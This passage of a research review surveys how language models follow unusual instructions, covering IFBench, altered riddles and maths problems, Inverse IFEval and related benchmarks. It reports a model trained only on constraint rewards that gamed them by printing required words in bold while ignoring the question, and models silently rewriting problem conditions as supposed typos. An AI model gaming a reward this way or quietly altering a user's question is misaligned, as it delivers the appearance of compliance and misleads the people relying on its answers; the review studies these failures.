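But IFBench is also harder by design. One constraint asks for ten palindromes of at least five letters each, and another allows only words whose length is a prime number. A model not trained specifically for either test would probably score lower on IFBench, so the gap of nearly 50 points reflects difficulty as well as unfamiliarity.

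One of the paper's training experiments separates them better, because it keeps the constraints and changes only the numbers in them. For a limit on the number of sentences, for example, the training prompts used limits from 20 to 40, and the test prompts used limits from 1 to 20. Models trained this way scored consistently lower on IFEval than models trained on the test range. Training on a wider range that included the test values worked as well as training on the test range, and often better. If a model had simply learned to obey the stated number, the range it was trained on shouldn't affect its score. However, a limit of 30 sentences gives little practice in stopping early, since many answers are shorter than that.

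### Training on more varied rules

A program can check each constraint, so it can supply the reward in reinforcement learning. Pyatkin and colleagues wrote 29 new constraint types for training, combined them with IFEval's 25, and put up to five or six constraints in a prompt. Their version of Tülu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, rose from 81.1% to 92.2% on IFEval and from 25.5% to 44.6% on IFBench. On IFBench's constraints about individual words, it improved from 7.0% to 48.1%. No IFBench constraint type was in the training set, so training on some constraint types improved performance on others. Adding more IFEval constraints to the training mix affected IFBench scores less than IFEval scores, but a larger and more varied set still helped.

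*VerIF* (2025) similarly found that training on five broad types of constraint improved performance on most other types in IFEval, but less than on the five trained types.

The training method made less difference on unfamiliar rules. Pyatkin and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with training on pairs of better and worse answers, starting from the same Tülu model and using the same prompts. Reinforcement learning was ahead by 10 points on IFEval (89.65% against 79.67%) but by only 1.3 points on IFBench (30.6% against 29.3%). The IFBench gap is well within the noise, since *ComplexIF* (2026) reports a 95% margin of error of about ±5.6 points for a score near 45% on the benchmark's 300 prompts.

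Rewarding the model only for meeting constraints made its answers worse overall. One training prompt was a question about how far a flower shop should cut its prices, and the answer had to include certain words, highlighted sections and at least 972 words. The trained model ignored the question and repeatedly printed the required words in bold. Its AlpacaEval score fell from 33.5 to 21.3. Adding a reward for generally good answers brought the score back up to 31.6, but the IFBench score after 1,100 training steps was only 30%.

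### Scores in 2026

In 2025, leading models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on IFBench. By May 2026, according to Ai2, Grok 4.20 had reached 82.9%, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 77.1% and GPT-5.5 75.9%. Three Claude models, including Opus 4.7, scored between 54.3% and 58.6%. The *IFBench Benchmark* leaderboard from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, lists Grok 4.3 first at 83.3%, followed by Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 at 82.9%. IFBench has 300 prompts, so these top scores are effectively tied.

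Current models can comply with most of these constraints, but this may not show that they generalise, because the constraints and the checking code have been public since 2025 and developers could have trained on similar ones. Differences between companies' models suggest that general ability alone doesn't ensure exact compliance. Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tied at 57 points on Artificial Analysis's broader index, yet differed by about 20 points or more on IFBench. Declan Jackson of Artificial Analysis told Ai2 that instruction following rarely improves as a by-product of training in coding and tool use.

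Success on single prompts also carries over only partly to conversations. In *ComplexIF*, which spreads constraints over several turns, seven open-weight models scored between 46% and 67% of their strict IFBench scores. Conversation length did not seem to cause the drop, since the researchers found no effect between 4 and 10 user turns. The two sets of scores are not fully comparable, because the IFBench runs had the models' extended reasoning switched off and the tests differ in more than the number of turns.

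### Gains on other benchmarks

Ren, He and colleagues (2025), in *Instructions are all you need*, extended this kind of training to constraints that a program can't check, such as style. They add constraints to an instruction one at a time and collect a response at each stage. If one stage tells the model to be formal, the response from that stage is a positive example of formality, and the response from the stage before is a negative one. A small classifier is trained on these pairs and supplies the reward, while programs still check the simple constraints.

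They trained eight models and tested them on three benchmarks they class as in-domain and five they class as out-of-domain, meaning that the constraints differ from those in training. On WritingBench, an out-of-domain benchmark with a much smaller scale than the others, changes ranged from −0.5 to +0.4. The gains on the other benchmarks, in points and averaged over the eight models, are as follows:

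| Benchmark | Class | Average gain | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | in-domain | 10.1 | 2.6 to 21.6 |
| CFBench | in-domain | 5.3 | 2.0 to 9.0 |
| FollowBench | in-domain | 4.1 | 1.7 to 7.4 |
| MultiChallenge | out-of-domain | 3.6 | 0.4 to 9.6 |
| ComplexBench | out-of-domain | 3.0 | 0.9 to 5.5 |
| AgentIF | out-of-domain | 2.8 | −0.3 to 6.1 |
| Collie | out-of-domain | 2.5 | 0.2 to 4.8 |

Instruction-following training seems to transfer to other domains, though the gains are smaller and some are close to zero. The benchmarks measure different things, so their points aren't exactly comparable. Outside IFEval, the difference between the two classes is fairly small.

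Ren and colleagues also looked at why compliance improved. They asked a reasoning model to write a poem about a cat in fewer than 13 sentences, with no commas and with a title in double angle brackets. Before training, the model listed all three requirements in its reasoning, but then wrote 15 sentences, used commas and left out the title. It had evidently understood the rules but failed to follow them. After training, it met all three. GPT-4.1's ratings of how well the models' reasoning matched their responses also rose after training on two benchmarks. This suggests the training mainly helped models follow instructions they already understood, although the ratings depend on another model's judgement.

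### Why answering transfers more easily than exactness

Hewitt and colleagues found broad transfer, while Pyatkin and colleagues found overfitting, but the two studies measured different things. A judge comparing two answers mostly notices whether a response is sensible and useful. IFBench's programs check only whether it meets the constraints. The bold words about the flower shop would do well on one measure and very badly on the other.

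Pretraining also prepares models better for answering questions than for following unusual constraints. The web is full of questions followed by answers, so fine-tuning only has to make that familiar kind of text more probable, and even three crude rules can partly do this. Hardly anyone writes paragraphs in which each word starts with the next letter of the alphabet. To produce one, a model has to keep track of its position and repeatedly choose words to which it would otherwise assign low probability. The preference for predictable text that Clymer and colleagues found in reward models would help with ordinary answers but hinder this task. Nobody has tested this combined explanation directly, but it fits both sets of results.

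It also fits recent evidence from coding agents. *Harness-IF* (2026) tested 12 models on 60 coding tasks with many rules each. When rules opposed what the models do by default, every model followed them less often than rules in general, by 5.81 points on average. GPT-5.5 followed them 77.0% of the time, compared with 83.1% for rules in general. Models in these tasks therefore usually followed rules that went against their habits, though somewhat less reliably. But most of the rules were ones a programmer might plausibly set, unlike those in Inverse IFEval, a benchmark built to reverse trained habits.

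## Familiar problems with one rule changed

A harder test than a list of plausible coding rules is to take a problem that a model has probably seen many times and change one condition so that the well-known answer is wrong. Researchers have also changed pictures and physical laws this way, but a model's working is easier to check line by line in arithmetic, puzzles and riddles.

### Adding in base 9

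In *Reasoning or Reciting*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2024) changed the usual assumptions of 11 tasks. They first released the paper in 2023, so the models they tested, which included GPT-4, are now several generations old.

One task is addition in base 9, which has only the digits 0 to 8, so each column carries at nine instead of ten. To add 27 and 62, the solver starts with the right-hand column, where 7 + 2 makes nine, and writes 0 and carries 1. In the left-hand column, 2 + 6 + 1 also makes nine, which gives another 0 and another carry, so the answer is 100. A model that answers 89, the ordinary sum, has reverted to base 10, because base 9 has no digit 9.

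GPT-4 got over 95% of base-10 additions right but fewer than 20% in base 9, according to The Decoder's *Language models like GPT-4 memorize more than they reason, study finds*. MIT News reports the same pattern for musical chord fingering and chess problems with slightly different starting positions. In other tasks described by Wu and colleagues, models had to run Python code in which lists count from 1 instead of 0, or conclude that corgis are plants from the premises that corgis are reptiles and reptiles are plants.

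*Reasoning or Reciting* also gave the models comprehension checks. For base 9, a suitable check could be to name the number after 18, which is 20. GPT-4 usually passed these checks but still did worse on the altered tasks, which suggests that it understood the changed rules but failed to apply them. Most scores on the altered tasks were above chance, so some of the models' skill did carry over.

A model that fails to apply a changed rule may not be falling back on the familiar one, though. Webb et al. (2025) tested GPT-4 on problems with an invented alphabet, where the solver has to work out how far apart two letters are. GPT-4 identified small intervals correctly only 10.8% of the time, and it solved more problems when it could run code than when it only wrote out its reasoning. It may have counted badly without falling back on the ordinary alphabet. For base 9, it would help to know how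 many of GPT-4's wrong answers would have been right in base 10.

Newer models still do much worse on altered versions of other problems. In *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4 answered 86.0% of genuine riddles correctly, but only 43.3% of copies with the trick removed.

### Problems that invite the old solution

Altered problems can be easier than the originals, which rules out extra difficulty as the explanation. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) presents 164 altered problems, 84 in mathematics and 80 based on ten well-known puzzles. The mathematics problems came from 220 originals in the AIME, a US school competition, and the hardest level of MATH500, a standard test. GPT-4o mini wrote five altered versions of each original. Another model, o4-mini, discarded versions that contradicted themselves, had no solution or could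 be solved in the old way, and a person with mathematical training reviewed the rest.

In one original problem, two runners race six times. The first runner wins the opening race, and after that each runner has a 2/3 chance of winning if they won the previous race and a 1/3 chance if they lost it. The solver has to find the probability that the first runner wins exactly five races. In an altered version, there is only one race, which the first runner wins, so the probability that the first runner wins exactly one race is 1.

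The altered puzzles are often trivial. In one, the task is to measure 3 gallons of water with four jugs, one of which holds 3 gallons. Another is the rabbit puzzle behind the Fibonacci numbers, in which a pair of rabbits keeps multiplying, except that the pair is now permanently infertile. An ordinary model correctly answered that the number of rabbits stays the same. A reasoning model treated the infertility as temporary and calculated the usual sequence.

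Jang and colleagues wanted to exclude attempts in which a model had simply misread the problem. They had GPT-4o mini read the first 15 paragraphs of each attempt and judge whether any of the reasoning resembled steps of the correct solution. If so, they counted the condition as understood. They then calculated

accuracy given understanding = attempts understood and correct ÷ attempts understood

Qwen3-32B can run with or without extended reasoning. With reasoning on, the judge found understanding in 96.3% of its attempts at the puzzles, but only 38.3% of those attempts ended in the right answer. With reasoning off, the judge found understanding in 84.2% of attempts, and 74.3% of those ended in the right answer.

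The table gives accuracy given understanding for seven pairs of models. In four of them, the same model ran with reasoning off and on.

| Ordinary model | Reasoning model | Altered AIME, ordinary | Altered AIME, reasoning | Puzzles, ordinary | Puzzles, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, off | Qwen3-32B, on | 45.1% | 33.3% | 74.3% | 38.3% |
| Qwen3-235B, off | Qwen3-235B, on | 46.2% | 24.1% | 74.2% | 38.5% |
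| Gemini 2.5 Flash, off | Gemini 2.5 Flash, on | 58.6% | 50.5% | 70.1% | 69.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, off | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on | 57.8% | 57.0% | 80.0% | 65.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | QwQ-32B | 59.1% | 49.2% | 40.9% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek V3 | DeepSeek R1 | 54.7% | 49.1% | 66.2% | 51.7% |
| ChatGPT-4o | o3-mini | 38.3% | 36.9% | 63.6% | 59.3% |

The reasoning models did worse in every row. The gap ranges from close to zero, for Claude on the AIME problems and Gemini on the puzzles, to very large for the two Qwen3 models. The reported margins on the AIME scores are about 5 to 8 points, so several of those differences could be noise.

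The understanding check is weaker than asking a model to apply the rule to a small example, because an attempt can match one step of the correct solution without showing that the model grasped the condition. The check may also favour ordinary models. Their answers are often short, so the first 15 paragraphs can include the final answer, and the judge may then mark mostly the correct attempts as understood. Plain accuracy avoids this problem. Qwen3-32B's accuracy on the puzzles still fell from 67.7% to 37.2% when it reasoned, but QwQ-32B scored 38.4%, compared with 30.2% for its ordinary counterpart.

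Three of the six altered mathematics problems that the paper prints as samples are also faulty. One asks for every x such that (x² + 2x + 1)/(x² − 1) = 2 and lists x = −1 as a solution, although that makes the denominator zero. Another gives the nine letters a to i different values from 1 to 9, with a to f consecutive, and asks for the smallest positive value of (abc − def)/(ghi). Its worked solution reaches 1/36, but (1·5·6 − 2·3·4)/(7·8·9) equals 1/84, which is smaller. The third asks for the least possible sum of two numbers, but one of them can be as close to 1 as you like without reaching it, so there is no least sum.

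A model that solves such a problem correctly is marked wrong, and more careful reasoning might make that more likely. Lee, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Inertia in Large Reasoning Models via Latent Spike Steering*, later removed ambiguous items and near-duplicates from the 84 mathematics problems, leaving 52. Three small reasoning models still scored 46.5% to 56.5% on these, so faulty questions probably don't explain most of the failures.

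### How the old solution takes over

Jang and colleagues describe three patterns in the models' reasoning. In *interpretation overload*, the model considers several readings of a plain statement and switches between them. In *input distrust*, it treats part of the question as a typo or mistranslation. For example, a model was told that a puzzle was not a Tower of Hanoi problem, but it treated the statement as a misprint and solved the puzzle as a Tower of Hanoi problem. In *partial instruction attention*, the model follows only some of the instructions, typically the later or more noticeable ones.

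They also measured when the familiar solution appeared. A separate program turned each paragraph of reasoning into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and did the same for the solutions to the original and altered problems. The *contamination ratio* is the share of paragraphs closer to the original solution:

contamination ratio = paragraphs closer to the original solution ÷ all paragraphs

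Accuracy hardly changed until this ratio reached about 40%, and then it dropped sharply. In the reasoning models' wrong answers, contamination tended to increase as the reasoning went on. This is consistent with the models reverting to the old solution late in their reasoning, but a paragraph can also resemble the old solution because both problems need the same algebra.

If long reasoning causes these errors, stopping it early should help. When Jang and colleagues made Qwen3-32B answer after 2,000 tokens of reasoning, its accuracy on the altered AIME problems rose from 29.6% to 51.5%, but its accuracy on the original problems fell from 72.8% to 28.7%. A user would therefore have to know in advance whether a problem had been altered to decide whether to limit the reasoning. For o4-mini, however, raising the reasoning effort setting from low to high increased accuracy on the altered MATH500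 problems from 26.5% to 38.5%.

Training for reasoning may make a model more rigid. Jang and colleagues found that five models derived from Qwen2.5-7B by different kinds of reinforcement learning all scored lower than it did on the altered AIME problems. But two models derived from the larger Qwen2.5-32B had higher plain accuracy than the original, so reinforcement learning doesn't always have this effect.

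### Riddles without a trick

Fascendini and colleagues collected 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each so that it no longer needed a clever answer. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. The usual answer is that his horse is called Sunday. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, and the answer is that Monday comes after Sunday.

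Nine models answered every question ten times, each time giving one answer and a one-sentence explanation. The researchers report that none of the models used extended reasoning. They also gave each of 100 people three genuine riddles and three altered ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the models' answers, and its accuracy scores agreed closely with a person's on a sample of 240. The last column shows how many of the genuine riddles each model could complete almost word for word after reading the first 40%.

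| Solver | Genuine riddles correct | Altered riddles correct | Riddles recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% | 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.3% | 47.0% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3% | 46.1% | 27% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% | 30% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.0% | 39.3% | 30% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 73.5% | 50.7% | 3% |
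| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.4% | 50.4% | 10% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% | not tested |

Models were better at the genuine riddles and people at the altered ones. Models had looked for a trick in 90.8% of their wrong answers to altered riddles. Recalling the original riddle seems to have made these errors more likely. If a model had a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, a one-standard-deviation improvement in recall raised that to about 59% for the genuine riddle but lowered it to about 43% for the altered one.

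A model can memorise the original riddle without reverting to its answer when the riddle is altered. Gemini 3.1 Pro recalled as many of the original riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 but answered 86.0% of the altered ones correctly, compared with 34.6% for Opus. The results don't explain the difference.

The comparison with people isn't entirely fair. The researchers excluded answers from participants who already knew a riddle, so the remaining participants had no memorised solution to repeat. A fairer comparison would use people who knew the original riddles well, some of whom would probably give the original answer by mistake.

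Some questions also still sound like riddles after the researchers have removed the trick. When someone asks how it is possible for a cowboy to arrive on Sunday, stay one night and leave on Monday, a listener may suspect a trick. People who saw the same wording mostly answered literally, so it is possible to ignore that suggestion. But the models had no instruction to take the words literally. The results therefore show that models rely on a familiar pattern when the content calls for something else, but they don't test whether an explicit rule would have prevented this.

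### Ignoring the prompt or obeying it blindly

A model that always believed the prompt over its memory would make different mistakes. Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, use the question "If Paris were located in Italy, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand?" To answer "Italy", a model has to ignore its stored fact that Paris is in France but still use the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. If it ignores the premise, it will answer "France". A model that always follows the premise will get this question right, but it may also say the Eiffel Tower is in Canada when the premise is that New York is in Canada, even though that premise doesn't affect where the tower is.

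Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 on yes-or-no questions about causes, where guessing would give 50%. Each prompt began with an assumption, and the results depended on how it related to what the models already knew:

- When the assumption matched ordinary knowledge, accuracy was between 90% and 100%.
- When it added something new, accuracy fell to between 60% and 75%. In one example, heavy rain makes a boy called Timmy eat vegetables, and the question is whether heavy rain improves his health.
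- When it contradicted ordinary knowledge, accuracy was close to 50%. In one example, heavy rain makes deserts expand, and the question is whether it helps cacti grow.
- When it was irrelevant, the models did well, and GPT-5 was almost perfect.

The results for contradictions are worse than one would expect from a model like GPT-5, and the questions may be part of the reason. A language model generated the chains of events, and the basic prompt invited the models to extrapolate beyond the given context without making clear which ordinary facts still applied. For example, if rain now makes deserts expand, it's unclear whether it still waters the plants. Answering "no" might be reasonable even when the official answer was "yes".

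The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o on 160 worked examples. Accuracy on new information rose to about 90%, but on contradictions it improved only slightly.

To see why, Yamin and colleagues trained small models from scratch on an invented network of facts. Each fact linked two items, and the models learned to combine two links, as in going from the Eiffel Tower to Paris and then to France. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on questions with a false premise. The premise changed the first link in a third of the questions, changed the second link in another third, and was irrelevant in the rest.

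At first the models learned to repeat whatever item the premise named. This is always right when the premise changes the second link, as in the question about Paris and Italy. With more training they improved on questions where the premise changed the first link, but got worse on those where it changed the second. They had learned to use a premise but not to tell when it mattered, and they never did well on questions where it was irrelevant, although these made up a third of the training set.

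Fine-tuning doesn't always damage a model's stored knowledge in this way. When the researchers fine-tuned the same kind of model to write out both links of a true fact, it reached 100% accuracy. When they mixed the false premises into the original training, accuracy approached 100% on all three kinds of question. Yamin and colleagues caution that such training can reduce performance on factual tasks. Only a developer can do it, so a scientist with an unusual protocol has to work with the model as it is.

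### Reminders halfway through

The simplest thing a user can do is add a warning. Lee and colleagues put this one at the start of the prompt: "An unusual condition is given. Do not overinterpret." They argue that it influences only the beginning of the reasoning, and that familiar patterns can take over again later because nothing corrects the model after that. Jang and colleagues found that contamination grows during wrong answers, which fits this explanation.

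Lee and colleagues' alternative is to insert a reminder during the reasoning. At each token, a model computes a long list of numbers called a hidden state. If h is the hidden state at one token and h′ the state at the next, the relative size of the change is

‖h′ − h‖ ÷ ‖h‖

where ‖ ‖ means the length of the list treated as an arrow. Their program looks for unusually large changes and checks whether the state has also sharply reversed direction. If it has, the program inserts a sentence telling the model to check that its new direction is "grounded in the text". If the model has returned to a state like one at an earlier reversal, the program tells it that it is going in circles and should look for a simpler approach.

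They compared the two methods on the 52 altered mathematics problems, averaging five runs.

| Model | No help | Warning at the start | Reminders during reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 46.5% | 50.4% | 53.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 48.1% | 47.7% | 54.6% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 56.5% | 67.7% | 58.9% |

Reminders worked better than the warning for the two DeepSeek models. But the warning worked much better for Qwen3-4B, which had the best score without help. One problem is worth almost 2 points, so the gains from reminders equal one to four problems, while Qwen's gain from the warning equals nearly six. The warning's effect evidently lasted long enough to help Qwen, even though the model's answers averaged more than 11,000 tokens.

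Lee and colleagues didn't measure whether the warning's influence faded. Their comparison changes both the warning's wording and its timing, so either could explain the difference. To test for fading, one could give the same warning at the start, after 2,000 tokens and after 5,000 tokens, and see where it helped most.

They also found that stopping DeepSeek-7B early, when it showed a large internal change and was confident of its next token, lowered its accuracy from 48.1% to 33.1%. Jang and colleagues, however, had improved Qwen3-32B's accuracy on altered problems by stopping it after a fixed number of tokens. The two studies used different models and stopping rules, so it is hard to say which result would hold more widely.

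### Is it reasonable to suspect a typing error?

The models could be defended on the grounds that people often miscopy famous problems. If four in five texts that look like a famous problem with one odd condition contained a copying error, and the rest a deliberate change, a reader who knew this would be right to suspect an error. Fascendini and colleagues consider a similar defence of the models that looked for tricks in altered riddles, since nearly all riddles online do have one. They reply that even if this inference is rational, the models still fail to check whether the question in front of them needs a trick.

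The defence is stronger for some problems than for others. In one problem that survived Lee and colleagues' filtering, Sam carries a leaking 2-gallon bucket of milk, and (2/3)ⁿ gallons remain after n miles. After his 3-mile walk, the formula gives 8/27 of a gallon. DeepSeek-7B answered 16/27, treating the formula as missing a factor of 2 because it gives only 1 gallon at the start. The bucket might have been half full, but it is reasonable to suspect a mistake there. It is harder to explain a statement that a puzzle is not a Tower of Hanoi problem as a mistake.

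A model shouldn't silently change a question, even when it has good reason to suspect a mistake. A technician who thinks a protocol contains a misprint should ask, or follow it as written and note the doubt. Similarly, a model could answer 8/27 and add that the formula looks odd.

Jang and colleagues tested whether Qwen3-32B fails on altered problems because it mistakes the changes for typing errors. They told the model that the problem contained no typing errors and that it had to follow the instructions. If such mistakes were the whole cause, this hint should have removed most of the gap between altered and original problems. The best of three versions of the hint raised accuracy on the altered AIME problems from 29.6% to 42.7% and on the altered MATH500 problems from 30.6% to 40.5%. With the same hint, the model scored 75.7% and 85.5% on the original problems, which is 33 and 45 points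 higher. Mistaking the changes for typing errors therefore seems to explain some of the failures, but not all of them.

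## Instructions that reverse a trained habit

A model can overlook an altered condition in a famous riddle because the rest of the riddle looks familiar. An instruction such as "do not use a list" is harder to overlook, so several benchmarks keep the material ordinary and make only the request unusual.

### Eight conventions turned around

People who write example answers for fine-tuning tend to share conventions such as answering correctly, spelling properly, dividing advice into points and putting comments in code. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) listed such conventions and wrote questions that go against them for their benchmark, *Inverse IFEval*, which they presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026.

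It has 1,012 questions in 23 domains, half in Chinese and half in English. Experts wrote the first questions of each type, language models generated many more, and experts reviewed the ones that passed automatic filters.

| Type | Questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code without comments | 198 | Write a command that exports a database, with no comments |
| Deliberately incorrect answers | 186 | Answer ten easy questions, but get only five right |
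| Instructional induction | 154 | Two friends run to the end of a 400-metre path at different speeds. How far does each run? |
| Mid-turn modification | 108 | The user asks several questions about gemstones, withdraws them all, and asks how many sides a triangle has |
| Counterfactual answering | 108 | Name the author of *The Hound of the Baskervilles*, using only a passage that credits H. G. Wells |
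| Question correction | 90 | Answer a multiple-choice question that has no correct option |
| Intentional textual flaws | 86 | Explain traffic lights in three sentences with one, two and three typing errors |
| Counter-conventional formatting | 82 | Give ten pieces of fitness advice without a list or separate paragraphs |

Other language models judged the answers. The first judge agreed with human experts 88% of the time. Zhang and colleagues then chose the most accurate judge for each type and improved its instructions, which raised agreement to 98%. They seem to have measured both figures on the same set of answers, so the 98% may be slightly too high.

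The scores, in per cent, cover models from 2025:

| Model | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| o3, high effort | 75.7 | 76.5 |
| o3-mini | 74.7 | 75.3 |
| GPT-5, high effort | 73.7 | 76.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.6 | 74.5 |
| Claude 4 Opus, thinking | 67.2 | 73.8 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 54.2 | 70.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 50.3 | 47.5 |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct | 40.3 | 43.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 34.4 | 35.9 |
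| Qwen3-30B Instruct | 30.4 | 31.4 |

A model can score low for reasons other than falling back on its habits. Doubao-1.6-Thinking clearly did fall back on them when it was told to answer only one of five easy questions correctly and answered all five correctly. But Claude 4 Opus overcame the habit of correct spelling on the traffic-light question and failed because it miscounted, putting four misspellings in a sentence that needed three. GPT-OSS-120B, told to avoid "bullet point format", wrote a numbered list, which might be reversion or just a literal reading of the instruction. The benchmark counts all three as failures. It also has no ordinary version of each question, so readers can't tell whether a model could have done the underlying task.

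### Where extended reasoning helps

Reasoning models did better overall. The clearest evidence comes from Doubao-Seed-1.6, a single model that can run with reasoning on or off, because it scored higher with reasoning on in both languages. The two versions of Qwen3-235B may also differ in their training, but their scores on the English questions show where the difference arises:

| Type | Thinking | Instruct |
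|---|---|---|
| Deliberately incorrect answers | 58.4% | 21.9% |
| Counter-conventional formatting | 57.9% | 21.7% |
| Intentional textual flaws | 56.6% | 35.7% |
| Counterfactual answering | 68.5% | 51.9% |
| Mid-turn modification | 64.8% | 59.3% |
| Code without comments | 79.7% | 85.4% |
| Instructional induction | 40.3% | 46.8% |
| Question correction | 5.9% | 34.8% |

Reasoning helped most on tasks that reward planning, such as deciding in advance which answers to get wrong. It did not help with flawed questions. On question correction, the Thinking version scored far lower in Chinese as well, and the Thinking version of Qwen3-30B scored far lower in both languages. Reasoning models similarly persist with their usual approach on altered maths problems.

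For example, Claude 4 Opus was asked for the weight of an empty cup that weighs 150 grams when full of water and 100 grams after someone pours out two-thirds of the water. Claude correctly calculated 75 grams and noted that this wasn't among the options, but then chose 45 grams as "a reasonable middle value". However, these questions don't tell the model to reject bad options, and a multiple-choice question normally asks for one of them. A model that picks the nearest option may be following the format too faithfully, so these questions are weak evidence that models ignore instructions.

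Zhang and colleagues also sampled 32 answers to each question and kept the best. Four of the five models they tested this way scored close to 90% or higher, which they take as a sign that better training could fix the problem. But this test is lenient, like giving talkie a hundred attempts at each Python problem, and a user usually needs a model to comply the first time.

### Rankings and newer models

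Doing well on an ordinary instruction test does not guarantee that a model will follow instructions that reverse a trained habit. Among 15 models, Qwen3-235B Instruct ranked fifth on IFEval but last on Inverse IFEval, while o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini ranked near the top on both. Models without extended reasoning generally dropped the most places from IFEval to Inverse IFEval.

More recent tests find that habits still matter, though less dramatically. *Harness-IF* identified coding rules that go against models' habits by running tasks without each rule and observing what nine models did. Where it lacked such evidence, its authors decided how to label the rule. Models scored lower on rules that oppose habits, by between 3.6 points for GLM-5.1 and 7.4 for Seed-2.0-Pro. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest overall score of the 12 models but still lost 7.3 points, so a model that follows more rules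 overall isn't necessarily less dependent on its habits.

Models differ in their formatting habits, so *ReFormBench* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) first asks each model a question with no formatting requirements. A ban on bullet points then opposes the habit of a model that answered with bullet points, but matches the habit of one that answered in plain paragraphs. Given one requirement at a time, Qwen3.6-27B met 86.8% of those that opposed its habits and 91.3% of those that matched them. With three requirements in one prompt, the figures were 84.1% and 87.3%.

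A difference of three to five points is far smaller than the failures on Inverse IFEval would suggest. The newer test uses formatting that users might want, and the model reasons before it answers. But Gao and colleagues compared only one model this way, and a single unprompted answer only roughly indicates a model's habits.

The researchers measured how reliably ten models follow instructions that reverse their habits. A model succeeds on a requirement only if it meets it in every version of the prompt that includes it, even as the other requirements change. Kimi K3 did this for 80.2% of individual requirements, GPT-5.6 Sol for 78.6% and Claude Opus 4.6 for 63.7%. The researchers had removed the easiest prompts, so these figures probably understate how the models would do on typical requests. Each model also has its own set of habits to overcome, so the comparison between models is inexact.

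### The same question with two instructions

*Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, released in July 2026, applies its paired design to three tasks:

- In multiple-choice questions, the standard instruction is to choose the correct option, and the non-standard one is to choose an incorrect option.
- In sentiment classification, the model reports whether a text is positive or negative, and then has to report the opposite.
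- In arithmetic word problems, the model gives the answer, and then has to give twice the answer.

The paper defines an *instruction-following failure rate* from the results:

failure rate = questions with the original correct answer under both instructions ÷ questions answered correctly under the standard instruction

Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly under the standard instruction. When told to choose an incorrect option, it still chooses the correct one for 60 of those 80. Its failure rate is 60 ÷ 80, or 75%, which excludes the 20 questions it didn't answer correctly under the standard instruction.

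The experiment used five Qwen3.5 models with extended reasoning switched off. Each result below is the average failure rate over three wordings of the instructions.

| Parameters | School reading questions | School science questions | Film reviews | Word problems (MAWPS) | Word problems (MultiArith) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 95.7% | 79.8% | 93.6% | 60.8% | 60.7% |
| 2 billion | 98.0% | 92.1% | 84.1% | 24.2% | 21.5% |
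| 4 billion | 80.7% | 36.1% | 36.8% | 25.2% | 19.9% |
| 9 billion | 25.1% | 20.1% | 49.9% | 4.2% | 5.2% |
| 27 billion | 4.2% | 0.5% | 8.6% | 5.6% | 17.7% |

The smallest models could often do the ordinary task but kept doing it when told to do something else. The 2-billion-parameter model answered 81% of the reading questions correctly, and nearly always gave the same correct answers when asked for wrong ones. Larger models generally failed less often. On MultiArith, however, the largest model solved 97% of the problems normally, but when asked to double the answer, it gave the original answer more often than the 9-billion-parameter model did.

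Wording also mattered a great deal for the middle-sized models. On a set of financial news sentences, the 9-billion-parameter model had an average failure rate of 57%, with a reported standard deviation of 47 points across the three wordings, so the best and worst wordings must have differed by at least 82 points. One wording asked the model to classify the text and "return the opposite sentiment", while another asked it to identify the correct label and not output it. The differences between wordings suggest that some failures came from misunderstanding the instruction, but the experiment had no comprehension check to confirm this.

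A model can also have a low failure rate without following the instruction. In arithmetic, any number except the original answer lowers the rate, including a wrong attempt at doubling. In multiple choice, a model that guesses at random among four options would have a failure rate of 25%, about the same as the 9-billion-parameter model's rate on the reading questions. Guessing can't explain the very high rates, so they are easier to interpret.

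These are all small models from one family, so the trend may not continue at larger sizes. The much larger DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 0% in English on related questions in Inverse IFEval, which ask for an exact number of deliberately wrong answers. That requirement makes the task harder, but the result suggests that size alone isn't enough.

### When extra constraints spoil the answer

A model can also follow an instruction and get the task wrong as a result. Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, measured this with a score they call SustainScore. They proceeded as follows:

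1. Give the model a set of problems and keep those it solves.
2. Describe features of each correct answer as constraints, one each for method, length, style, keywords and structure.
3. Add these five constraints to the original problem and ask again.
4. Calculate the percentage of problems the model still solves.

For example, if a correct answer used two linear equations and ran to 143 words, the new prompt could require both. The model's first answer already meets the constraints, so they can't make the problem impossible. A person checked 200 of the constraints and found that 195 matched the original answer.

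The researchers tested 21 models on mathematics, code, and questions that require combining facts from several sources.

| Model | Mathematics | Combining facts | Code | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.7% | 85.0% | 92.6% | 91.4% |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct | 97.8% | 83.2% | 84.7% | 88.5% |
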